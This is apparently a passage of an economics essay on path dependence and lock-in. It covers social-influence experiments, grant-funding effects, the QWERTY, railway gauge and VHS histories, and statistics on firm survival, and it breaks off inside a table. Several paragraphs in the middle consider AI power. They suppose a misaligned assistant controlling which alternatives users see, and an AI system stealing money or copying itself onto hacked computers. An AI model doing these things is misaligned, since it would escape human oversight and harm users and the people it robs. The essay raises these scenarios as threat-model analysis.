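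The press release presents the petition experiment as another case of success breeding success, but *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) reports no significant effect. Both use the same data, but the press release counts the petitions that got at least one more signature, while the article compares the average number of new signatures, which was 2.32 with the gift and 1.74 without. If the gift had done nothing, chance would still produce a gap like that about 8% of the time, and researchers usually accept no more than 5%. The 200 petitions drew too few signatures, with or without the gift, to settle whether it had an effect.

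The 2016 team therefore posted 400 petitions of their own, all about economic inequality. They addressed four tax proposals to each of the 50 US states, with a moral and an economic version of each proposal. Sixty volunteers who agreed with all the petitions supplied the 5, 23, 41 or 59 genuine signatures that each one started with. One stranger then signed 321 of the 400. When such repeat signers are excluded, the average number of new signatures rose with the starting number, from 0.47 to 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81. This trend is unlikely to be due to chance, but chance becomes a plausible explanation if the repeat signers are included.

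The effect was tiny. It took about 150 signatures to attract one more. Including the signatures those would attract in turn, the increase is less than 1% of the original number. Support would grow without limit in this way only if each signature attracted at least one other.

Real campaigns can also grow in ways the experiment deliberately excluded. None of the petitions started with enough signatures to reach Change.org's list of popular petitions, and the volunteers did not pass them on to friends. These other sources of growth may be powerful. In *A Field-Experimental Study of Emergent Mobilization in Online Collective Action*, Gonzalez Vaillant, Tyagi and colleagues (2015) found extreme differences in final support among similar petitions on the same site, even after accounting for the number of initial signatures. The visible signature count probably did not cause those differences.

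### When a false lead corrects itself

People clearly follow others to some degree. Whether they follow closely enough to keep an inferior option on top is a separate question, and van de Rijt proposed a test for it in 2019. Suppose that people choose in turn between A and B, and that most would choose B if they knew nothing about earlier choices. By accident, A is ahead. It can keep its lead only if

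P(next person chooses A) ≥ A's share of all earlier choices.

Otherwise the process is self-correcting, and later people see an ever weaker signal in A's favour.

In van de Rijt's example, only 15% of people would choose A on their own, but 95% of the early choosers happened to pick it. If newcomers give equal weight to their own preferences and the crowd's choices, 55% of them choose A. Once they are as numerous as the early choosers, A's overall share is 75%, and only 45% of the next people choose it. The decline stops only at 15%, where newcomers choose A at the same rate as the people before them. Giving more weight to the crowd slows the decline but does not change where it ends. If people gave the crowd nine times as much weight as their own preference, 87% would choose A at first, which is still less than 95%. A false lead can last only if, at some level of popularity, an extra percentage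 point of popularity raises the share of newcomers choosing A by more than one point.

Van de Rijt applied the test to six earlier studies, including Music Lab and the 2014 field experiments. In the oldest, from the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the length of a line after hearing several actors give an obviously wrong answer. Goeree and colleagues (2007) had people guess which of two urns a ball came from after seeing earlier guesses. Margetts and colleagues (2011) compared petitions showing over a million signatures with ones showing fewer than a hundred. Willer and colleagues (2009) asked people to rate three wines after reading four invented ratings. The wines were identical except that one contained vinegar.

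In each row below, the option with the early lead was worse than its rival or no better.

| Experiment | Share of earlier choices | Share of next choices |
|---|---|---|
| Asch, all actors wrong | 100% | 37% |
| Asch, one correct answer among them | 88% | 9% |
| Wrong urn | 90% | 77% |
| Petition with a million signatures | 99% | 52% |
| Kickstarter, four donations against one | 80% | 66% |
| Epinions, four ratings against one | 80% | 48% |
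| One of two identical wines | 100% | 66% |
| Wine with vinegar | 88% | 17% |

The second figure is always lower than the first. The rows that begin at 100% are weak evidence, because an option could pass the test there only if everybody followed. The other rows are more convincing, particularly the urn experiment. Its participants were paid for correct guesses and would often have done better to copy the majority, but so many trusted the ball they had drawn that a mistaken majority could not last.

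Van de Rijt split each Music Lab world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's song ranking with the ranking among independent listeners. The later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first run, the average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.63 to 0.78. Independent listeners would have produced 0.79, so the correction was nearly complete. In the second run, where popular songs stood at the top of the page, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66 against a benchmark of 0.75, so the correction was only partial.

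Salganik and Watts had concluded from the same experiments that inequality and unpredictability had levelled off and would have changed little with more time. The two conclusions are compatible, because the songs' market shares can keep differing between worlds while their ranking converges. In Music Lab, popularity exaggerated differences in appeal throughout the experiments, but it reversed them less and less over time.

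### A longer test, and two ways to lock in

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show a full recovery. Van de Rijt therefore recruited 5,068 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to choose between two options on seven subjects, including wallpaper, music and film stars who might run for president. The options in each pair were deliberately close in popularity, and 31% to 41% of people who saw no counts of earlier choices chose the less popular one. Most participants saw counts, which began with a false lead of about 93% for the less popular option. The first hundred people split roughly evenly. Later participants preferred the other option, which finished ahead in all seven cases by margins similar to those among people who saw no counts.

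Recovery can still be slow in practice. The false lead was extreme as a percentage but consisted of only about 120 invented choices. If the weaker option has 93% of the first *N* choices and 40% of later people choose it, the better option catches up after about 4.3 × *N* new choices. That is about 500 choices in this experiment, but 430 million for a product with 100 million users.

The better option did not always recover when people could no longer see it. In a separate condition with 550 participants, people still saw the popularity counts, but each could choose only from the options that two random predecessors had picked. If both had made the same choice, the computer recorded it again for the newcomer without asking. With A at 93%, only 13% of people had any choice to make. If A's share is *x*, and a fraction *p* of those who can choose pick A, its expected share among newcomers is

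*x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*p*,

which is at least *x* whenever *p* is at least one half. Limited exposure on its own thus keeps a lead exactly where it is, and a slight preference for the leader then makes it grow. This happened for two of the seven questions, where 54% and 55% of those with a choice picked the option that only 40% and 31% had picked without counts. Both figures are only just above one half, so the evidence that these leads would have lasted is thin. But the case is a realistic one. A bookshop that stocks only bestsellers puts its customers in much the same position.

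False leads can also last when everyone sees both options. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, start from the observation that many people care which option is ahead but not by how much. The chance that someone chooses A may then jump as its share passes 50%. Call the size of this jump *M*, and let *d* be B's advantage over A when the two are equally popular. When A is barely ahead, the next person chooses it with probability

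(1 − *d* + *M*)/2,

which is more than one half exactly when *M* is larger than *d*. Suppose that 45% choose A and 55% choose B when they are level, so that *d* is 10 percentage points. If *M* is 20 points, A gets 35% of new choices when it is just behind and 55% when it is just ahead, so it can hold a small majority indefinitely. If *M* is only 6 points, it gets 48% when just ahead and soon loses the lead.

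Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested this on 57 questions from three earlier experiments. Where the jump was larger than the gap in appeal, the less appealing option ended at least one run with a majority in 27 of 28 cases. Where it was not, this happened in 5 of 29. Some runs had only a hundred participants, so a few of those majorities might have disappeared with time. Lock-in was most common in an experiment by Macy and colleagues (2019), in which Democrats and Republicans learned which party's supporters agreed more with a statement, but not by how much. In 19 of 20 cases, the party naturally less inclined to support the statement ended up supporting it more in at least one run. The signal normally weakens as a party loses its lead, but here it stayed at full strength until the lead was gone.

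These results also make van de Rijt's seven recoveries look less general. In his experiment, the questions with large jumps also happened to have large gaps in appeal between the options, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues think that options closer in appeal would probably have locked in. Even then, the winner is only slightly worse than the loser and may get only 55% of the choices, whereas in Arthur's model a technology that crosses the absorbing barrier takes every new adopter.

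### Grants and prizes in science

The sociologist Robert Merton named the Matthew effect in 1968, in an article on why eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. Credit brings money and better jobs, which may lead to more success. But eminent scientists may also be better at science, and because funders seldom award large grants at random, it is hard to tell how much of their later success comes from earlier credit.

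A funding cutoff can approximate a randomised experiment. The main Dutch research funder scores recent PhDs who apply for its €250,000 Veni grant and funds everyone above a line. Applicants just above and just below the line have almost the same score, so which side they fall on is close to luck. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers. Of the winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, against 10% of the losers. Not counting the Veni itself, the winners had received about €40,000 more in further funding after four years and €180,000 more after eight. By 2018, 28% of the winners were full professors, against 19% of the losers. Elsewhere in the ranking, applicants with neighbouring scores fared about equally well, which suggests that the grant, rather than ability, made the difference.

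Part of the gap arose because losers were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant. Only 40% did, compared with 59% of winners. Dividing the success rates by these figures shows that, among those who applied, about 25% of losers and 44% of winners succeeded. If losers had applied as often as winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%. Fewer applications therefore account for roughly a third of the gap, or less if the losers who didn't apply were also the weakest.

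The rest of the gap does not seem to come from better research, because winners and losers near the funding cutoff did not differ noticeably in publications or citations before or after the grant. Reviewers may have treated the first award as a sign of quality, or winners may have had more time to write a good second proposal.

Prestige had a smaller effect on readers. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) studied scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a coveted appointment in biomedicine. They compared papers these scientists had published before the appointment with similar papers by others. The appointment couldn't change the quality of papers already published, so any extra citations must come from status. Citations rose, but only a little and not for long. The effect was larger for papers of uncertain quality and for appointees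 who had been less prominent. This fits the Dutch result, because grant panels judge proposed work, whose quality is more uncertain than that of a finished paper.

A good position can also improve the work itself. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) compared matched pairs of researchers across a whole field to separate the effect of training at a prestigious institution from the effect of working at one. They concluded that prestigious workplaces made researchers more productive and prominent, and did not merely hire people who would have done well anywhere. Matching is weaker evidence than a lottery or a cutoff, because paired researchers may differ in ways nobody recorded. If the conclusion is right, a lucky first job leads to better research, which in turn leads to the next good job.

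### Being chosen and taking

These studies tested only humans, but AI agents can also converge on the same choice. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired agents that ran on language models from 2023 and 2024 and rewarded them for picking the same name. Each agent knew only its own recent encounters, but whole populations settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others even when agents had no preference at the start, and a large enough minority that always chose another name could overturn the convention. Because the agents gained by matching, their task was closer to drivers choosing a side of the road than to listeners choosing a song. The experiment does not show whether AI agents would abandon a popular option for a better one.

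An AI system that depends on people continuing to choose it is like the songs and petitions in these experiments. If it is worse than its rivals and users can tell, its lead should shrink. But "better" here only means that most people would pick the option on their own. A misaligned assistant may well be more pleasant and useful than a safer one, and the same process would then help it overtake the safer one. Correction also depends on people seeing the alternatives. An assistant that decides which products, news or rival assistants its users come across could put them in the same position as the participants whose two predecessors had made the same choice.

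An AI system that steals money, or copies itself onto computers it has broken into, does not need anyone to choose it. Van de Rijt's condition does not limit such a system, because its victims do not compare it with competitors. The system also gets no help from the kind of feedback that brought second donors to Kickstarter projects.

Beliefs about who will win might still matter, as they do in a coup. Asch's results suggest that this kind of consensus is easily broken, since the share of people who gave the wrong answer fell from 37% to 9% when one other person gave the correct one. But Asch's subjects risked only embarrassment, and people who feared punishment might keep quiet even after somebody had spoken up.

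If an actor steals its resources, its growth depends on how much each stolen dollar or computer helps it steal the next. Most of these experiments cannot measure that, because they gave people ratings, signatures or awards, which have value only if others respond to them. The Dutch grants did give people money, but the extra €250,000 had no visible effect on how much research the winners published.

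## Disputed histories of technological lock-in

Experiments on how success spreads last a few years at most, while claims of lock-in cover decades. Testing those claims requires historical evidence, but nobody can rerun history to see what else might have won. Economists have therefore spent forty years arguing over a few well-known cases, above all the QWERTY keyboard layout, named after the first six letters of its top row.

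### How QWERTY won

The economic historian Paul David introduced economists to the case of the QWERTY keyboard in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The paper begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Pressing a key on his machine swung a metal bar up against the underside of the paper. Bars that rose in quick succession tended to jam, and because the typist couldn't see the printing point, a jammed bar could print the same letter repeatedly before anyone noticed. Sholes spent about six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce jams. The arms maker E. Remington and Sons took on the machine in 1873, but it cost $125 and sold slowly. Americans owned only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s.

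By then, other inventors were building typewriters that had no typebars and so couldn't jam in this way. Two successful ones, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, had the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which are enough to spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option. David attributes this to touch typing, a faster method that appeared in the late 1880s and that typists learned on Remington's keyboard from the start.

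Three conditions then turned a small lead into lock-in. The first was technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of a system are useful only if they match. A typewriter was of little use to an office that couldn't find typists who knew its keyboard. The second was economies of scale in the system as a whole. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, QWERTY typists found work more easily, so more beginners learned the layout, which gave other offices a reason to buy QWERTY machines too. The third was near-irreversible investment in training. By the 1890s manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, while learning a new layout was hard for typists, so manufacturers built machines to suit the typists. Few employers would pay for retraining because typists could take the new skill to another firm.

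David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". He called it wrong by comparison with a rival keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that Dvorak's layout was so much faster that retraining would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

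### The Navy's typists

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. The best-known study they criticised was the Navy study, which economists had often cited. Liebowitz and Margolis could not find it through any library they tried, and eventually got a copy from an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts.

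*Typing Errors*, published in Reason in 1996, describes a US Navy study that retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75%. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and improved by only 28%, from 29 words a minute. But the Navy calculated the two gains differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the QWERTY group's average over the first four tests with its average over the last four, which hid any progress made within those tests. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half, so its true gain was probably nearer 50%. Both groups had also begun well below the Navy's standard of competence, and slow typists tend to improve with practice on any keyboard.

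Dvorak, then the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, seems to have run the experiment, and he also owned the patent. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025), the Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters because of the report, but the Treasury blocked the purchase. The Library of Congress (2023) still repeats the result, giving the reported gain as about 74%.

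Later tests were less favourable to Dvorak. An Australian Post Office study in 1953 found no advantage until the experimenters changed the procedure to remove what they called psychological impediments. In 1956 Earle Strong tested 20 typists for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. The Dvorak typists were less accurate than the QWERTY typists, and Strong advised against switching. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters reply that Strong had a grudge against Dvorak and had publicly opposed new layouts before the test began.

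More recent estimates of Dvorak's advantage are small. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite found an advantage of 2% to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. If retraining takes 83 hours, as it did in the Navy, and makes a typist 5% faster, the typist needs 83/0.05 = 1,660 hours of typing to recover the lost time. That is more than 40 weeks of full-time typing, and a 10% gain would still require about 20 weeks. For most people who already type, staying with QWERTY is sensible.

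Beginners have no old habits to unlearn, and in David's account they stay on QWERTY because other machines are scarce. Computers have largely removed that obstacle. The Apple IIc of the 1980s had a built-in switch to the Dvorak layout, and people can rearrange the keys with software on almost any computer today. Few do, perhaps because the gain is too small or because they learn the letters printed on the keys in front of them. The network effect that may have established QWERTY probably explains less of its survival now.

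### David's reply

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, a reply written for a summer school, David (1999) mostly discussed who has the burden of proof and did not defend the Navy study. He argued that once historians have shown that a market had strong network effects, economic theory gives no reason to presume that it chose the best option. He therefore thought that people who believe QWERTY is the best layout should have to show it.

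The economist Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not yet found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David considered this test circular because the company's decision depends on what typists already know, so it can't show whether society would have done better to start with another layout. The test also leaves out any losses to earlier generations who used manual typewriters.

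David also denied that path dependence requires a bad outcome. In his account, a process is path dependent if several stable outcomes were possible and the choice among them depended on considerations unrelated to the consequences that interest people now. A "historical accident" in this sense may be a rational decision.

Liebowitz and Margolis are more convincing than David on whether Dvorak was superior, since David's reply contains no new evidence that it was. They explain less about how QWERTY became dominant in the 1890s. They showed that users of other keyboards had also won typing contests, which counts against popular histories that credit QWERTY's success to an 1888 contest in Cincinnati, but David's explanation relies on typing lessons. Liebowitz and Margolis also suggested that manufacturers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but as Puffert points out, they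 gave no evidence that any did so in that period.

### A good design for a vanished machine

Neil Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* examines the question through the typewriter's mechanics. The early Remingtons held their typebars in a circular basket, where neighbouring bars jammed most easily. There were only 44 bars, so with 26 letters to place, some letters had to be neighbours. Kay worked out which letters would be neighbours under three keyboard layouts, then used a text search to count how often those pairs occur in *A Tale of Two Cities*.

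| Layout on the 1896 Remington | Risky pairs in the novel | One for every |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

The usual story is that Sholes separated common pairs of letters. Kay thinks he followed a simpler rule, which was to choose pairs that rarely occur in English wherever two letters had to be neighbours. QWERTY fits this rule so closely that chance is an unlikely explanation. QWERTY was far better for the machine it was designed for than Dvorak's layout would have been.

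Galbraith and Kay go further and argue that Sholes and a partner, James Densmore, kept the rule secret. Sholes's 1878 patent includes a drawing of the keyboard but does not claim the layout, which they say would have revealed the principle behind it. The evidence is thin. Galbraith and Kay examined about 600 letters and business papers, found hardly any discussion of keyboard design, and took the silence as a sign of secrecy. The partners may simply have thought the layout unimportant. After trying a new keyboard in 1872, Densmore wrote that the change made "but little or no difference". Sholes did not treat QWERTY as unbeatable either. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he applied in 1889 for a patent on a different layout, XPMCH.

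By the early twentieth century, typewriters that let typists see what they were typing had largely replaced the old design, and Sholes's rule no longer mattered much. Galbraith and Kay instead attribute QWERTY's survival to how often it lets typists alternate hands, which is faster than typing successive letters with one hand. They compared the layouts on the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common triples, and found QWERTY better than Dvorak. The sample is small, and they also cite a model of finger movements in which Dvorak comes out slightly ahead.

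Even if QWERTY was a good original design, it does not follow that its survival is not a case of path dependence. David, too, wrote that Sholes arranged the keys to keep the typebars from jamming. People now use the layout on phones, which have no typebars, because it suited a machine that went out of production more than a century ago. Kay's work refutes the idea that QWERTY began as a blunder or a fluke, but it does not refute David's broader claim that the keyboard's present form depends on its history.

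### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of this dispute arose because the two sides meant different things by path dependence. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* therefore distinguishes three degrees, based on whether the outcome is worse than an alternative and whether anyone could have avoided it.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, a factory owner may consider the long-term effects of a power system before choosing one that shapes the plant for decades.

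In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. Many early railway builders chose a track width for local traffic and could not foresee that their lines would become part of a national network.

In third-degree path dependence, people fail to take a better option that they could have known about and feasibly reached. Margolis and Liebowitz (1997), in *An Overview of Path Dependence*, imagine a version of Arthur's island where most people would rather drive on the right. An early driver keeps to the left, perhaps to avoid a puddle, and everyone ends up driving on the left.

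Only the last of these is a market failure. In the railway case, a government with the same information would have made the same mistake, so the cause was limited knowledge, not the market. The cost of organising a change also matters. Suppose a million typists would each gain $100 from a new keyboard but pay $60 to retrain, for a total net gain of $40 million. If getting them all to switch at once costs $10 million, they lose out on $30 million by keeping the old keyboard. If it costs $50 million, keeping the old keyboard is the better choice, even though every typist would prefer the new one if everyone else already used it.

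Liebowitz and Margolis expect third-degree cases to be rare for the same reason they doubted Arthur's model. A firm that spent the $10 million could charge the typists up to $40 million. David objects that this comes close to saying that markets cannot fail because they would correct any failure.

Britain's coal wagons are a better test of lock-in than QWERTY, because the possible gain was large. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the railways' "silly little bobtailed carriages". According to Puffert, the historian Van Vleck argued that small wagons suited customers who wanted small deliveries, but another historian, Scott, found that few customers benefited. Scott estimated that larger modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% on the investment. But collieries and other private owners held many of the wagons,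 and the law required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons. The small wagons remained until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

Whether this was a third-degree error depends on the cost of changing the law earlier, which Scott did not estimate. But the case shows that an expensive arrangement can last for decades, even when people know about a better one, if those with rights in the old system can obstruct the change.

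### Tracks that do not meet

Railway gauges, the distances between the rails, show that increasing returns need not produce a single winner. A new line usually copied the gauge of the lines it would connect to, so each region settled on one gauge, but the choice varied between regions. In the late 1830s some engineers wanted wider tracks to make room for more powerful locomotives, and from the 1860s others wanted narrower ones that could take tighter curves in the mountains. By the 1870s North America had six widely used gauges.

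Liebowitz and Margolis would expect people to remove differences in railway gauge when it pays to do so, and often they did. North American railways adopted a common gauge through mergers and agreements soon after long-distance traffic grew. Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its own gauge in 1892. But Australia and Argentina each still had three regional gauges when Puffert wrote, and the gauge still changed at the border between France and Spain. Spain's economy had become much more closely tied to its neighbours', but converting its network would have cost an estimated $5 billion.

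Timing explains much of the difference. The cost of conversion rises with every mile of track, while the benefit depends on how much traffic crosses the boundary. The smaller network can convert while it is still small if the traffic comes early, but if the network grows first, conversion may be too expensive by the time it becomes worthwhile. Wherever railways agreed on a common gauge, they chose one of the earliest rather than a new one designed for modern trains.

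### The tape that won and then disappeared

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975, with cassettes that held one hour of recording. JVC was working on a rival format, VHS. When the companies compared machines a year later, Sony's representatives thought VHS was a copy of Betamax. The important difference was the size of the cassette. Sony wanted one as small as a paperback, while JVC wanted one that held two hours, enough for a film. After Sony also reached two hours, the American company RCA asked JVC's parent, Matsushita, for a machine that could record a football game. Six weeks later Matsushita had one that could record for four hours.

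RCA began selling a VHS recorder in the summer of 1977 for $1,000. Zenith, which sold Sony's Betamax recorders under its own name, cut its price to $996, but within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. By 1983 Betamax had 12% of the world market.

Arthur used the contest between VHS and Betamax as an example of increasing returns and suggested, tentatively, that the worse format might have won. Liebowitz and Margolis found little support for that. In four reviews, *Consumer Reports* rated the VHS picture better twice, preferred Betamax once and found no difference once. They also point out that Betamax lost a lead of about two years, whereas a simple account of lock-in would predict that the early leader wins.

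Feedback still played a part. Puffert cites a 1992 study in which Michael Cusumano and colleagues found that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so. The researchers trace VHS's initial lead to JVC's strategy: it shared the format with major competitors, its partners built factories quickly, and its tapes ran longer. Film rental became important later, when VHS was already well ahead, and helped drive Betamax out. Strategy and feedback are compatible explanations. Longer tapes may well have put VHS in front, but by the early 1980s Betamax could record five hours and VHS eight. Few people needed the extra three, so feedback probably explains why such a small difference left Betamax with so few buyers.

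VHS then had almost the whole market, along with the rental shops and household film collections that should have protected it. DVDs still replaced it in the 2000s, and Funai, the last known maker of VHS recorders, stopped making them in 2016. Buyers could keep an old recorder next to a new DVD player, so they did not have to abandon their tapes when they switched.

### Lasting standards and lasting firms

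A standard can last without keeping any firm dominant. Sholes sold the rights to the typewriter in 1873, and because nobody had patented the QWERTY layout, Remington's rivals could copy it and sell machines to typists who had learned on a Remington. Nobody collects a fee for the standard railway gauge. IBM lost control of the personal computer, but the machine's basic design survived. The survival of a standard is therefore poor evidence that dominant firms last, and a firm's decline doesn't show that its standard has disappeared. A firm can also dominate a market without locking anyone in, as Sony did when it had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years.

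The argument about AI-held power requires that the power persist, but not that the AI system be inferior. A system might be better than any alternative at everything it does and still hold power that people could not take back. Much of Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism therefore does not apply here, since they readily accept that early choices can have lasting effects. But it does weaken QWERTY as evidence of how strong lock-in can be. If Dvorak's layout is only a few percent better, QWERTY has never had to withstand a much better rival. The coal wagons withstood one for decades, while VHS faced one and lost.

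General reliance on AI resembles QWERTY more closely than the power of any one system does. The layout outlasted many typewriter makers because retraining typists cost more than changing machines. Similarly, an organisation that no longer employs anyone who can do its work without AI may be able to switch systems easily but find it very expensive to go back to people. As with Spain's railways, reversing course could become prohibitively expensive before anyone saw a reason to do it.

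## Statistics on how long firms stay dominant

VHS lost its dominance, but one case can't show how long dominance usually lasts. Economists and marketing researchers have tried to find out from the records of thousands of firms and brands. Their estimates range from about a decade to more than half a century, partly because the studies measure different things.

A firm's dominance can be measured by whether it survives as a separate company, whether it still outsells its rivals, its share of total sales, and its profit. A firm can do well on one measure while declining on another. In an article for NYU Stern, the marketing professor Peter Golder writes that Underwood was the leading typewriter brand in 1923 and was profitable until the mid-1950s. IBM had about the same revenue as Underwood in 1937 but was 15 times as large by 1957. Olivetti bought Underwood a few years later.

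Rank is a more direct measure of lasting dominance than survival, market share or profit. A firm must survive to stay dominant, but most surviving firms were never dominant. A high market share on one date doesn't show how long the lead will last, and a firm can earn high profits without leading its market. Rank is also limited, because a long run in first place doesn't show that rivals are unable to overturn the lead.

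### How long listed companies survive

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales to a financial database and as dead when it stopped. Half of the companies were gone after about ten years, whatever their line of business. A company's chance of disappearing in a given year was roughly the same at every age, except that it was lower in the first few years on the stock market. The study therefore found little support for older theories that young firms are the most fragile because they lack experience, or that old firms are because they become rigid.

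Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of these deaths, and bankruptcies and liquidations for only 8%. If the largest firm in a market buys the second largest, the database records a death, even though the merger has strengthened the leader's dominance.

Loderer and Waelchli (2013), in *The End of the Corporate Life Cycle*, found that the hazards of takeover and financial failure both fell as firms got older. They studied 10,219 US listed firms from 1978 to 2009, excluding banks, utilities and firms listed for less than five years. They estimated that a 25-year-old firm's hazard could be as much as 35% below that of a 5-year-old firm.

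An average hazard can fall even if no firm becomes safer. Suppose that half of all firms have a 12% chance of disappearing each year and the other half have a 2% chance. The average is 7% at first, but after twenty years only about a tenth of the survivors are from the riskier half, so the average falls to 3%. Loderer and Waelchli allowed for such hidden differences in their statistical model and still found that the hazard fell with age.

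The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Loderer and Waelchli estimate that about 30% of firms that reach the age of 20 are still independent at 40. That implies a hazard of 6% a year, close to the other study's figure. They also count age from incorporation instead of the first sales report, and adjust for size, profitability and other traits, so the two teams did not test quite the same claim.

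Loderer and Waelchli's explanation is that firms become less likely to be taken over as they age because older firms tend to be well run but have few opportunities to grow, so a buyer has little to gain from acquiring them. This has little to do with dominance. They call such firms "buggy whip makers", and in 2009 the group included Coca-Cola, McDonald's and Xerox. The profitability of these firms falls towards the average as they age. When a whole industry is in distress, older firms are more likely to fail than younger ones.

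### What a hazard rate implies over fifty years

If the hazard stays at *λ* a year, the share of firms left after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), and the half-life is ln 2/*λ*, or about 0.693/*λ*. (This treats losses as spread evenly through the year.) A half-life of ten years therefore means a hazard of about 6.9% a year. Fifty years is five half-lives, so about 3% of firms last that long. Small changes in the hazard matter a great deal over such periods:

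| Hazard per year | Half-life | Left after 50 years | Left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 10 years | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 5.9% | 12 years | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 18% | 3.1% |
| 1.0% | 69 years | 61% | 37% |

Cutting the annual hazard by one percentage point, from 6.9% to 5.9%, raises the chance of lasting fifty years by two thirds. Halving it from 6.9% makes the chance almost six times as large. Few studies can estimate a hazard to within a percentage point, so any forecast of which firms will still be around in fifty years is very uncertain.

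A hazard that falls with age has a similar effect. If it starts at 6.9% a year and drops by 35% after twenty years, 6.5% of firms last fifty years, about twice as many as under a constant hazard. There are signs of this in the data of Daepp and colleagues, where the best-fitting curve levels off with about 7.5% of firms never disappearing. On that curve about 10% of firms last fifty years, while a constant hazard with the same half-life would leave fewer than 4%.

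The constant rate does not hold over centuries. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if the world had 100 million companies with a hazard of 10% a year, about 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several firms in Japan and Europe have lasted for hundreds of years. The Japanese company Kongo Gumi was founded in 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

None of this means that firms last forever. If the hazard is proportional to 1/age^*k*, some firms last forever only if *k* is greater than 1, which would make the hazard fall by more than 80% between ages 5 and 25. The largest drop that Loderer and Waelchli report is 35%, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.27. They conclude that all listed firms eventually disappear as independent organisations.

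### How long leaders stay first

Studies of market leadership have lacked a benchmark, so economists can disagree about whether twenty years is a long time for a typical leader to stay on top. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate*, proposed comparing real leaders with a market in which leading brings neither an advantage nor a disadvantage. In such a market, the gap between the top two firms is equally likely to widen or narrow each year, so it follows a random walk, like the lead in Arthur's model before it reaches a barrier.

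A firm can stay ahead for a surprisingly long time by chance alone. Suppose the gap between two equally good firms changes at random each year, and the leader starts ahead by five times the typical yearly change. The probability that its rival hasn't caught up after *n* years is about 2Φ(5/√*n*) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 68% after 25 years, 38% after 100 years and 20% after 400 years. The leader's yearly risk of being caught falls as time passes, because leaders that have lasted a long time have usually drifted far ahead.

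Sutton applied the test to 45 Japanese manufacturing industries, from beer to cash registers, over more than twenty years from the mid-1970s. Japan suited the test because only one merger in the sample involved leading firms. Over one 15-year period, the second-largest firm overtook the leader in 11 industries, compared with 14.7 expected by chance, a difference too small to rule out luck. Sutton also tested 18 industries where the top two firms had drawn level at some point. In the second half of the years that followed, they changed places again in 5 industries, compared with an expected 9. So few changes would happen by chance only about 5% of the time.

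Sutton cautiously concluded that leaders last somewhat longer than they would by chance, but he found no single cause. Margarine makers kept introducing new varieties, but their market shares hardly moved because they copied one another immediately. Cash register makers repeatedly overtook each other as electronics replaced mechanical parts. In beer, years of new packaging had little effect, and then one new product moved Asahi from fourth place to second.

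*The persistence of market leadership* (Kato and Honjo, 2009) estimates that leaders in Japanese manufacturing kept their position for an average of 20 years from 1975, and longer in capital-intensive industries and those where the law allowed cartels. *Times are a Changin'?* (Schneck, 2018) collects comparable counts from Japan, Britain and Canada. Golder's article adds American brands, and identifies the 1923 leaders from a survey that asked 1,024 students which brand they thought of first in each category. The last column below gives the constant hazard of losing the lead that would produce each result.

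| Leaders | Years between counts | Still first | Implied hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 British industries | 7 | 59% | 7.5% |
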